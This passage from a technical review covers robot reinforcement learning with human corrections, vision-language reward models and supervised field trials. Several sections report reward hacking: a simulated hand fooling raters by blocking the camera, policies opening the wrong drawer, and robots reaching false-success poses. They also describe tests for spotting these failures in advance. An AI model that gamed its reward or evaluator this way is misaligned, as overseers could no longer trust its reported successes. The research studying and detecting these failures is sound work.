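The labels are also relative. Amin and colleagues usually set ε so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts count as positive, or about 10% for T-shirts and shorts, where they wanted a faster policy. A poor policy therefore gets about as many positive labels as a good one, so the number of positive labels doesn't measure how well the robot is doing.

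### Acting on the label

During training, the policy receives the label as an extra line of text in its input. The researchers leave the label out 30% of the time so that the policy also learns to act without it. When the robot is in use, the line always reads "Advantage: positive". TIDE uses the same method with a label for who acted, whereas RECAP's label is an estimate of how well the action worked.

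The resulting policy is

π_new(a | o) ∝ π_old(a | o) · [π_old(a | positive, o) / π_old(a | o)]^β.

Here π_old describes the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The fraction is above 1 for actions that are more common among the positive examples than in the data as a whole. The exponent β controls how strongly the new policy favours these actions. With β = 1, the formula reduces to π_old(a | positive, o), which is how the policy acts when its input contains the positive label.

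Suppose the data contain many situations in which a towel corner has folded under. The robot pulled left in 70% of them and right in 30%. Positive labels went to 20% of the left pulls and 80% of the right pulls. Positive left pulls make up 14% of all cases and positive right pulls 24%, so with β = 1 the new policy pulls right with probability 24/38, or 63%. With β = 2, the probability is 87%. Amin and colleagues mostly use β = 1, and sometimes values between 1.5 and 2.5, because high values can make the movements too aggressive.

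In theory, the formula guarantees an improvement over π_old if the advantages are correct. On a real robot the advantages are estimates, and if the value function had scored a hidden crumple as progress, the formula would have made hidden crumples more common.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with their own model, which they had trained on demonstrations of each task. They measured the success rate and successes per hour, and human raters judged each attempt.

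The largest gains came in making a double espresso and in folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts. In both tasks, successes per hour more than doubled and failures fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

The trials with T-shirts and shorts used no corrections. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by 50% over both rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes needed more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 supervised ones in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the starting level after the second. The final policy folded and labelled about 90% of the boxes within the ten-minute limit.

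Another experiment shows how much a person can change a robot's behaviour by redefining success. The robot often folded one orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers began to count an attempt as successful only if it ended with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no further demonstrations of the right fold and no human takeovers, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

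Physical Intelligence also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso and for more than two hours doing laundry in an unfamiliar home. The company conducted both these demonstrations and the measured tests itself. When the researchers trained two established reinforcement-learning methods on the same data, both did much worse than RECAP, but the researchers had adapted those methods to the company's model themselves.

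### Learning where corrections are consistent

RECAP treats every part of a correction as equally good. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company AgiBot and South China University of Technology point out that a person may be consistent in some respects and not in others. For example, someone plugging in a phone charger might lower it in nearly the same way each time but turn the wrist differently.

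BEE keeps a VLA frozen and trains a small policy that adjusts each movement the VLA proposes. A second program, the correction model, predicts how a person would have changed the proposal. For each dimension of the movement, such as the angle of one joint, it gives a predicted corrected value âᵢ and a spread σᵢ. The small policy then looks for movements with a high estimated value while keeping

ρ = (1/D) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

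below a fixed limit, where aᵢ is the policy's own choice and D is the number of dimensions. Training enforces the limit through a penalty, so the policy sometimes exceeds it.

On the charging task, corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. If the spreads are 0.3 and 0.1, for example, a departure of 0.1 from the predicted correction adds only 0.11 to the sum in the least consistent joint, but 1 in the most consistent. The robot therefore stays close to the person's corrections in joints where they are consistent and has more freedom in the others.

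Each method had data from 90 robot attempts for each real task and 45 for the simulated one. The table gives success rates from three test rounds of 20 attempts each. RLT also trains a small policy on top of a frozen VLA and accepts corrections, but it doesn't model their consistency. DSRL steers the VLA by choosing the VLA's starting noise and cannot use corrections.

| Task | VLA before this training | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
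|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The average includes one simulated task, and the charger and cloth figures cover only the delicate final phase. On the three real tasks alone, BEE still leads, averaging 91.7% against 51.1% for RLT and 46.1% for DSRL. The data limit also affected the results, since RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as many online attempts.

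A version of DAgger, which trains the robot to copy human corrections, lowered the same vision-language-action model's success rate at plugging in the charger from 90% to 63.3%. Operators corrected the robot mainly at the final contact, where Zhao and colleagues found raw corrections too inconsistent to use as training targets.

BEE still needed a lot of human help during training, with people controlling 12.2% of the steps in the charger task and 65.3% in the cloth task. Consistent corrections can also be wrong. If an operator always tilts the charger slightly the wrong way, the spread is small and BEE holds the policy close to the mistake. Zhao and colleagues add that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse, and they leave training with several operators to future work.

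### Staying near human actions without copying them

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to use imperfect corrections. The system, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, starts with 20 demonstrations of each task.

The system first trains a reference policy on successful human actions and estimates how much reward those actions lead to. Training then penalizes the main value function if it rates the reference action below this estimate. This floor helps in long tasks, where a success at the end would otherwise be slow to raise the values of the early steps. The system also lowers the value of up to ten robot actions before each takeover. If the person marks a state as unrecoverable, the system gives it the value of an attempt that never succeeds.

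The second component is a boundary around the actions that people have taken in similar states. Inside it, the policy follows the estimated values and is not penalized for differing from the human action. For actions outside it, the system replaces the estimated value with one that is always lower than the reference action's and decreases further with distance. The policy therefore can't choose an untested movement merely because the value function overestimates it.

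In an experiment on routing two cables, a version with an added penalty for departing from the reference action inside the fence reached 45% success after about 70 minutes. The version without the penalty reached 90%, and the reference policy alone reached 65%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the results support going beyond imitation.

Removing the fence raised success in assembling gears from 95% to 100% and cut the robot's completion time by about half. But on cable routing, removing the fence reduced success by 18.3 percentage points, and removing the value floor and the lowered values reduced it from 95% to 46.7%.

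ReF-HIL took between 18 and 63 minutes of active training to reach 90% success on its five tasks, excluding training before the robot began to practise. The table shows the results for the final policies, each tested in 60 attempts without help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
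| Assembling gears | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a mains plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

### Why HIL-SERL scored so low elsewhere

HIL-SERL had a 100% success rate on all twelve of its developers' tasks but no more than 16.7% in this study. HG-DAgger, which it had outperformed in the original study, beat it on every task. HIL-SERL did no better in the BEE study, where it scored 0% on the snack and bowl tasks even though the operator was in control for over 90% of the training steps.

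Zhao and colleagues attribute their result to HIL-SERL having too little data. It trains its policy from scratch, and a few dozen attempts are far too few for tasks that last up to a minute. BEE, by contrast, started from a VLA already trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task. The comparison is therefore useful to a developer who already has such a VLA, but it doesn't show which method learns better from scratch.

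That explanation doesn't cover the ReF-HIL tests, in which all the methods started with the same 20 demonstrations. Training time may partly explain those results. HIL-SERL needed 2.5 hours for its USB plug, while ReF-HIL reached 90% on the mains plug in about 41 minutes. If the comparison ended soon after that, HIL-SERL was still early in its training. Luo, Wang and colleagues also adapted the public software to their own robot and gave every method the same inputs and movements. These changes may have removed some of the design choices that HIL-SERL's developers consider essential.

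In all these comparisons, a team tested its own method against others, and a team usually knows best how to tune its own system. The low scores therefore don't show that the original results were wrong, but they do suggest that a developer who adopts HIL-SERL for a new robot shouldn't count on a perfect success rate after two hours. The ranges in the ReF-HIL and BEE papers measure variation between rounds of testing, not between training runs.

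### What people control and what they never check

In all these systems, people still choose the task, the objects on the table and the area where the arm may start. They also decide what counts as success, by providing examples for the classifier in HIL-SERL, labelling attempts in RECAP, and pressing a button when the job is done in three of the four BEE tasks. A classifier automates much of this judging, but the policy may learn to exploit its errors. Resets often need a person too, and Amin and colleagues list resets, labels and takeovers as the reasons their system is not fully autonomous.

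Someone standing by the robot can also stop it in an emergency, but what the robot learns from the stop depends on the reward. In HIL-SERL, an attempt that nearly breaks a circuit board gets no reward, the same as one that runs out of time. RECAP's failure penalty is also the same for both. A supervisor who wants the robot to treat near-accidents as worse than delays has to put that into the reward. ReF-HIL's button for unrecoverable states partly does this, but it marks states from which the task can't succeed, which may be harmless. HIL-SERL uses a low-level controller to limit how hard the arm can push during practice, so an exploratory movement does less damage before anybody reacts.

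Most of the robot's own actions get no individual review. In the charger task, the robot controlled 88% of the training steps, and the operator used a button to give one verdict on each attempt. The ReF-HIL arm receives ten commands a second, or about 25,000 over the 41 minutes of plug training. A supervisor can watch the whole session and still not know which movements the training program is making more likely.

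The value estimates are less visible to human supervisors. A BEE run makes between 20,000 and 90,000 training updates, and no person approves any of them.

Developers can check some of these estimates afterwards. Luo, Wang and colleagues took a recorded cable-routing attempt and compared the predicted reward at each step with the reward that followed. After five minutes of training, the predictions were off by 0.136 on average with their value floor and by 0.648 without it. They chose one successful attempt, so the check is weak evidence about failures. The same comparison on failed attempts would show whether the predicted reward fell when the mistake happened, and a person could review those attempts first.

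## Tests of reward models that replace the human judge

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without writing a reward for each task. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a reward model learned to predict which clip they would prefer. OpenAI's announcement of the work describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. This fooled the people comparing the clips, so training reinforced the behavior. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

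People supplied the judgments in that experiment, but this is impractical when a robot makes thousands of attempts. Watching 5,000 attempts of 30 seconds each would take one person 42 hours. Developers therefore increasingly use a pretrained model to score the recordings.

### The case for learning mainly from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI agents in general should get most of their training data from their own interaction with the world. They say that imitating people can make a system competent but can't take it beyond what people already know, and that useful human data is running out. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by itself.

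Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that come from a person rating an action before its consequences are known. Such ratings limit learning because the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater underestimates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from consequences in the world, such as a heart rate or an exam result. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts, because the person has eaten it. People would still set the goals, through a learned function that selects and combines such measurements. Users could correct this function when they are dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

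A reward model that uses camera images meets their standard only in part. It scores an attempt after the consequences have happened, but it bases the score on how they look. Their argument therefore gives more support to measuring a drawer's position than to using a model to classify whether the drawer looks open.

### How a vision-language model scores an attempt

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. To use one as a reward model, a developer gives it frames from a recording and the robot's instruction, asks how well the robot did, and converts the answer into a number. The model can score a new task from the frames and the instruction alone, without the new examples that HIL-SERL's success classifier needed for every task.

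In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to judge robots' attempts in place of a human. The models score each attempt from 1 (nothing relevant to the task changed) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement).

Most recordings in public robot datasets show successes, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. They sometimes kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, so the robot appeared to stop before finishing. With some real failures from another dataset, this gave about 45,000 scored examples for training. People checked the 2,831 examples in a separate test set.

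### Why training finds the errors

A single score can't capture everything people care about, so different behaviours can receive the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, calls this compression. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with better work. Optimisation then moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is less reliable. The survey's examples include robots that exploit the camera angle.

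A low error rate on a fixed set of recordings can therefore be misleading. Training can make a rare error common, as with the towel whose crumpled part was tucked out of the camera's view.

Lee and colleagues found basic errors in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained partly on robot data. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that never opened the drawer, and 2 out of 5 to one that did. It also gave full marks for putting a toy monkey on a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey above it. When asked to describe the recording in which the drawer stayed shut, the model correctly listed the objects on the table but falsely stated that the gripper's fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had pulled back.

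They then trained a real robot arm on these two tasks with rewards from three sources. The table shows success rates in 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| A person scoring every attempt | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward had also made smaller errors than the Gemini model on the test set. Its scores were off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.91 for Gemini. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy correlated strongly with how often the policy trained on it succeeded (r = 0.83). Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a fixed test set is useful for predicting how well training will work. However, their evidence is about overall success rates, and a policy can succeed more often while one kind of failure becomes more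 common.

### The right action on the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CRITICHACK*. (They are a different team from the Luo and Xu who developed HIL-SERL.) Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed to do so and instead opened the upper drawer, which was already slightly open, by more than another 20 millimetres.

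The reward came from Robometer, another vision-language reward model. It received eight frames of each attempt and estimated the probability of success at the last frame. Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. The researchers then classified 512 new attempts by each trained policy, using the simulator's exact record of the drawers. For comparison, they also trained policies with a reward taken directly from the position of the middle drawer.

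Training with Robometer as the reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Both increased in all five runs. With the measured position as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

For each reward, three of the trained policies then controlled a real robot arm for a total of 120 trials, without further training. The researchers propose "Robometer, other drawers put back" as a repair.

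| Reward in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Measured position | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

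On the real robot, Robometer training added eight successes and nineteen wrong-drawer failures per 120 trials. The wrong-drawer failure rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the measured position, but the size of this gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. Because all the training took place in simulation, the hardware trials show that this failure carries over to a real robot, but not that training on real recordings would produce it.

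Developers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. On the starting policy's attempts, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But this figure mostly reflects the easy cases, which made up 352 of the 424 failures. These attempts mostly made no progress, and Robometer ranked successes above them 91% of the time. For the other 72 failures, which involved the wrong drawer, the rate was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

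Robometer apparently detected that a drawer had opened but not which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

In this test, RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, close to the top of its scale, even though its scoring instructions give the lowest mark to a robot that handles the wrong object. Its training data had also included videos paired with altered instructions.

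### An example with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. In that case the best policy reweights the old outcomes according to their scores:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score/β).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The example below uses β = 0.5 and assumes that every attempt with the same outcome receives the same score. The starting shares and scores are rounded averages from the drawer experiment. The scores for other failures follow from the overall averages.

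| Outcome | Attempts out of 100 | Robometer's score | Attempts after training | Score with other drawers put back | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17 | 0.64 | 29 | 0.61 | 32 |
| Wrong drawer | 14 | 0.61 | 23 | 0.19 | 11 |
| Other failure | 69 | 0.18 | 48 | 0.20 | 57 |

With Robometer's scores, the weight e^(score/0.5) is about 3.6 for the right drawer, 3.4 for the wrong one and 1.4 for other failures. Multiplying these weights by the old shares gives 61, 47 and 99, which add up to 207, so the right drawer's new share is 61/207, or 29%.

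The average score over all 100 attempts is 0.32. Weak optimisation makes an outcome more common if it scores above this average, and opening either the right or the wrong drawer does. Wrong-drawer failures therefore become more common even if the reward model doesn't score the wrong drawer higher than the right one. The policy makes fewer attempts that achieve nothing, and wrong-drawer failures replace some of them.

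Stronger optimisation can worsen the results, because in practice attempts with the same outcome receive different scores and the policy concentrates on the highest ones. In an experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts out of about 21,000 opened the wrong drawer. With a more restricted training method that focused on the highest scores, the success rate fell in both runs.

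To make the repair, Luo and colleagues copy the simulator's state after each attempt, return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and create new images for Robometer to score. In these images, a robot that opened only the upper drawer appears to have done nothing. This reduces wrong-drawer failures to 11 in the example, but in the experiment they stayed near their starting level. Creating new images without returning the objects did not help, so the benefit came from returning them. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object moved failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

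### A test to run before training

The mechanism depends only on the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so a developer can look for trouble before training.

1. Record between 120 and 512 attempts by the policy that is about to be trained.
2. Label each one as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
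4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

At 30 seconds a video, a person could label 120 attempts in an hour.

Step 4 requires some knowledge of the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt. Luo and colleagues also tested a stacking task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a similar cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. The researchers therefore predicted a problem in only one of three arrangements, where the wrong cube was in the higher-scoring position. Training in that arrangement raised wrong-cube stacks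 from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two arrangements, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose to 88% and 84%.

The test predicted correctly in all nine studies, and in seven of them it did so before training began. On videos of the starting policy on the real arm, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the test predicts the same problem with real images. Nobody has yet confirmed this by training on the real arm.

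The test also covers only the failures that someone thought to label. A developer who had never considered the upper drawer would group those attempts with the other failures, and their high scores would not be visible in the average.

### False successes and signals too weak to learn from

Training on a faulty reward can produce no successes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg, with a vision-language model judging at every step whether the task was complete. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. It had learned to reach positions that the model wrongly classified as success.

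On demonstrations of the task, the model wrongly approved just 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg. But it recognised only 0.6% of the clips in which the task was complete, so a policy could get more reward by looking nearly finished than by finishing.

In another simulated task, pulling a box with a stick, the same model approved no clips, whether or not they showed the task finished. A robot can't learn from such a reward, although it can't exploit it either. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from reward hacking by comparing the highest progress that a reward model reports with the robot's actual progress. If the reported progress is high but the actual progress is low, the policy has hacked the reward. If both are low, the failure is "signal-limited", meaning that the reward was too flat or too noisy to guide learning.

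SOLE-R1 is a reward model that writes a short explanation of what has changed at each step and then estimates progress. Its developers tested it on 40 tasks with robots that started from random movements and had no demonstrations. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini 3 Pro. When SOLE-R1 failed, its reward signal was usually too weak, whereas robots trained with the general-purpose models mostly hacked the reward.

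The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. Imagined success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a latch releasing, which accounted for 34% of its failures. Removing real failed attempts from its training data increased reward hacking, while removing the written explanations made weak signals more common.

The distinction determines what a supervisor should do next. A robot with a weak signal may hover near a handle for hours, and needs demonstrations or a more sensitive reward. A robot that has hacked its reward will get better at the wrong behaviour the longer it trains, so the supervisor should stop training and correct the reward. But comparing reported and real progress would probably not reveal the wrong-drawer problem, because Robometer's scores and the true success rate rose together.

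### Prompts, better models, people and sensors

Researchers have tried several remedies, though not all of them on real robots.

| Remedy | Where the robot trained | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the reward model's prompt | Simulation and real robot | One task, three training runs |
| RoboReward | Real robot | Two tasks, 20 trials each |
| SOLE-R1 | Simulation and real robot | Six tasks, one training run each |
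| Putting other objects back before scoring | Simulation | Drawer task, 120 trials |
| A person scoring every attempt | Real robot | Two tasks, 20 trials each |
| A person checking a sample | Not tested | Not tested |
| Measuring the outcome | Simulation and real robot | Drawer task, 120 trials; lid task, three training runs |

To improve the prompt, Gumbsch and colleagues let a second vision-language model rewrite it up to 100 times and kept each version that reduced errors on a few demonstrations. In a task of picking up a can, the share of unfinished clips that the first model wrongly approved fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of finished clips it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The researchers accepted this because they consider false approvals more harmful than missed successes.

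On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the new prompt worked about as well as a reward based on the gripper's position. After around 100 attempts, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original prompt. Every unfinished clip used to improve the prompt came from a demonstration that later succeeded. None showed a robot handling the wrong object, so the zero doesn't show whether the prompt would catch that mistake. Some of the new prompts contained odd conditions. One, for pushing a mug under a coffee machine, required a small green dot to be visible near the spout.

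Specialised reward models do better than general ones in their developers' tests, but RoboReward's results vary widely. Robots trained with it did poorly on most of the tasks in the *SOLE-R1* study and on the simulated tasks that Gumbsch and colleagues used. The robots in the *SOLE-R1* study started from random movements, and most of the images in both studies came from simulators, whereas RoboReward was trained on real videos. A developer would need to test it on their own robot, camera and task.

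Human scoring gave the best results in the real-robot comparison by Lee and colleagues. Training took 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person may have scored fewer than a hundred attempts. At that scale, a reward model saves little work. For longer training, a person could check a random sample, but reliably detecting a rise in wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25% would take about 200 labelled attempts before training and 200 after. Checking the highest-scoring attempts first should be quicker, since reward hacking produces failures with high scores. The person would also have to record which drawer opened, because the label "failure" doesn't distinguish wrong-drawer failures from others.

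Sensors avoid the errors that come from judging by appearance, but they measure only what someone chose to measure. In the lid task, the position-based reward counted a success if the gripper was within a few centimetres of the right place, even if the lid had slipped out. Likewise, a sensor on the middle drawer does not measure the upper one. Luo and colleagues counted every simulated attempt that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres, including those that also completed the task. Such attempts rose by 5 points when the reward was the measured position and by 15.7 points when it came from Robometer.

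A success rate leaves out such side effects and combines all failures into one figure. On the real arm, the policies trained with Robometer succeeded in 17.5% of trials, those trained with the measured position in 20.0%, and those trained with the repaired reward in 18.3%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more than twice as often as either of the others. Someone who tested a finished checkpoint only by counting successes could therefore approve any of the three.

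## Field trials from practice rooms to offices and schools

A robot that folds towels reliably on a laboratory table may still fail in a laundry or a private home. In staged deployment, a robot moves to a more open setting only after it has done well enough in the previous one. Developers can then find many of its mistakes where they do little harm. In two field studies, robots went through such stages while they were still learning. In one, a fleet of robots practised sorting waste and then worked in office buildings. In the other, a robot tutor learned from a supervisor in primary schools and later worked without her.

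### From simulation to the robot classrooms

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes two years of work at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots. The robots, each an arm on a wheeled base, sorted waste at stations with separate bins for recycling, compost and landfill. Office workers often use the wrong bin. A robot received a reward of 1 if it picked up a misplaced object, dropped it in the right bin and ended the attempt, and 0 otherwise.

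1. A simple script chose objects at random and tried to lift them, in simulation and on real robots. It succeeded about 20% of the time, which was enough to start learning from.
2. Reinforcement learning began in simulation. A separate network made the simulated images look more like real ones, so that the policy could also run on real robots.
3. Twenty robots practised at 20 waste stations in a laboratory setting that the researchers call "robot classrooms". Complete sorts were rare at first, so the robots trained on 15 tasks, from lifting any object to sorting, and success at the easy tasks led to occasional success at the harder ones.
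4. When the policy did well enough in the classrooms, the team installed it on 23 robots in three office buildings with 30 waste stations. Practice in the classrooms continued.

The robots practised under three limits. The arm could move only inside a box around the bins. A controller stopped any movement that would bring a part of the robot other than its fingers into contact with its surroundings. All motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object.

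The arms needed no steering, but staff filled the classroom bins and reshuffled the contents several times a day. People also looked at images of every attempt and marked whether the robot had sorted an object, and these marks served as the reward. The classrooms produced 540,000 attempts in four months, which would have taken 750 hours to label at five seconds each. Later developers hoped to hand this kind of work over to reward models.

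### Rebuilding office scenes for practice

The offices produced far less data, with 32,500 attempts in 14 months, or about 2,300 a month compared with 135,000 in the classrooms. A robot in an office can only sort what people throw away, and the pandemic kept many office workers at home. A particular arrangement of waste also tends to appear only once, so the robot gets a single chance to learn from it.

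Herzog and colleagues therefore rebuilt the most common office scenes in the classrooms, where robots could practise them repeatedly, and they updated the scenes occasionally. Each scene specifies how many objects of each kind start in each bin, but their positions are random. One scene has a bottle in the recycling bin, a bottle and a paper cup in the compost bin, and two clear cups and a disposable bowl in the landfill bin. The robot has to move the bottle in the compost bin to recycling and everything in the landfill bin to compost.

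The office recordings also went directly into training. They helped improve the policy, along with the program that recognised types of waste and the network that altered the simulated images. Each week, the team added the new attempts to all the earlier data, retrained the policy and sent the robots the checkpoint that scored best on recordings kept out of training.

Less than 6% of the real attempts took place in offices, and half of the training examples came from simulation. If the system drew evenly from the real recordings, about 3% of the training examples came from offices. The offices may have influenced the policy more through the scenes they inspired than through the recordings made there.

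### What the team measured in each place

The policy's results come from different tests in the classrooms and the offices.

| Stage | Data collected there | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Continuous, on 5,000 simulators | Policy trained only in simulation, tested on nine classroom scenes | 67% of misplaced objects sorted |
| Robot classrooms | 540,000 attempts | Final policy on the same nine scenes | 84% of misplaced objects sorted |
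| Offices, prepared waste | Not reported separately | One prepared scene in each building | 93% success, against 92.7% on matching classroom scenes |
| Offices, ordinary waste | 32,500 attempts | Weight of misplaced waste before and after the robot's work | Reduced by 39% to 53% |

The nine classroom scenes were difficult ones the robots had met in the offices. An improved hand-written script sorted 71% of the objects in them, 13 percentage points less than the learned policy. The researchers also tested three scenes with objects the robots had never handled, such as a keyboard and a banana. Performance on these three scenes improved most when they increased the real training data from half of the total to all of it.

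The matching scenes produced almost the same result in the classrooms as the 93% in the offices, so the office figure doesn't mean the robots worked better there. These scenes were probably easier than the average of the nine. The close agreement suggests that new rooms, lighting and floors caused little trouble as long as the waste was familiar.

Ordinary office waste was harder to sort because some bins overflowed, some packaging was too big for the gripper, and people left spilled liquids and tiny scraps of paper. In two periods when few people were in the buildings, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52%. In the busiest period, they reduced it by 39%. These percentages can't be compared directly with the results of the classroom tests, which counted a full bottle and a napkin as one object each instead of weighing them.

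The number of office visits behind these figures is also unclear. Herzog and colleagues report 3,803 visits to waste stations in total, but the visits they list for the three periods add up to only 343, with just 15 in one period. Dividing the 32,500 attempts by the larger total gives a plausible eight or nine per visit, but dividing by the smaller gives 95. The weight figures therefore probably cover only a fraction of the visits.

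### A robot tutor with a supervisor's veto

In the waste study, people judged attempts after they happened. A social robot may need supervision before it acts, because a child who loses trust in it may not trust it again. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) tested a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) at two primary schools in Plymouth, UK.

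The children, aged 8 to 10, played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen and had to keep ten animals alive by moving each one to something it could eat. A small humanoid robot sat across the screen and could choose from 655 actions, such as moving a mouse closer to some wheat, congratulating the child or repeating a rule.

1. The robot starts with no learned behaviour. A supervisor watches the game on a tablet, selects an action for the robot and marks what it depends on, such as the mouse and the wheat.
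2. The program stores the action, the state of the marked items and a positive reward.
3. Twice a second, the program compares the current game with its stored examples. If a similar situation led to a rewarded action, it may propose that action to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor can accept the proposal, refuse it or choose another action. A refusal stops the action and stores it with a negative reward.
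5. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay.

The last rule was meant to save work, since the supervisor would need to act less often as the proposals improved. But if the supervisor is looking elsewhere, the robot acts on a bad proposal. In the Atari experiments on blocking, by contrast, the game ran slowly enough for the person to check every action.

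The study included 75 children in three groups of 25. The first group had a passive robot, which gave instructions but no help during the game. The second had a robot that learned under supervision. The third had an autonomous robot, which used what the robot had learned with the second group. A program replaced the supervisor and accepted every proposal. The autonomous sessions therefore came after the supervised ones, while sessions with the passive robot ran alongside both. The researchers chose at random which child came next.

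One psychology student supervised all 25 sessions in the second group. She did not know the hypotheses or how the program learned, though she later became an author of the paper. She and another experimenter stayed in the room, out of the children's view, during the autonomous sessions.

### What the children did

Training took a little over three hours in total. The autonomous robot timed its actions much as the supervisor had, but it used most types of action either more often or less often than she did. Senft and colleagues attribute these differences to the learning program, which relied on some stored examples far more than others.

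The Bayes factors in the table show how strongly the results support a difference between each pair of groups. A value above 3 supports a difference, a value below one third supports no difference, and anything in between is inconclusive.

| Groups compared | Correct animal and food pairs found | Length of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised and passive | 512 | 118 |
| Autonomous and passive | 246 | 2.9 |
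| Supervised and autonomous | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Children with an active robot found more correct pairs than children with the passive one, whether or not the supervisor was in control. The effect on game length was less certain because a test across all three groups was inconclusive.

The help did not improve learning, as measured by tests before and after the game. With the passive robot, children gained on average 12% of the knowledge they had lacked, compared with 11% with the supervised robot and 14% with the autonomous one. The analysis supported no difference between the groups. A passive robot is also a weak baseline, and the researchers acknowledge that a hand-written program, or even random actions, might have done as well as the learned policy.

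### The supervisor's workload stayed the same

The numbers of proposals the supervisor accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself showed no trend over the 25 sessions. Senft and colleagues had expected her to accept more proposals and choose fewer actions herself as training went on.

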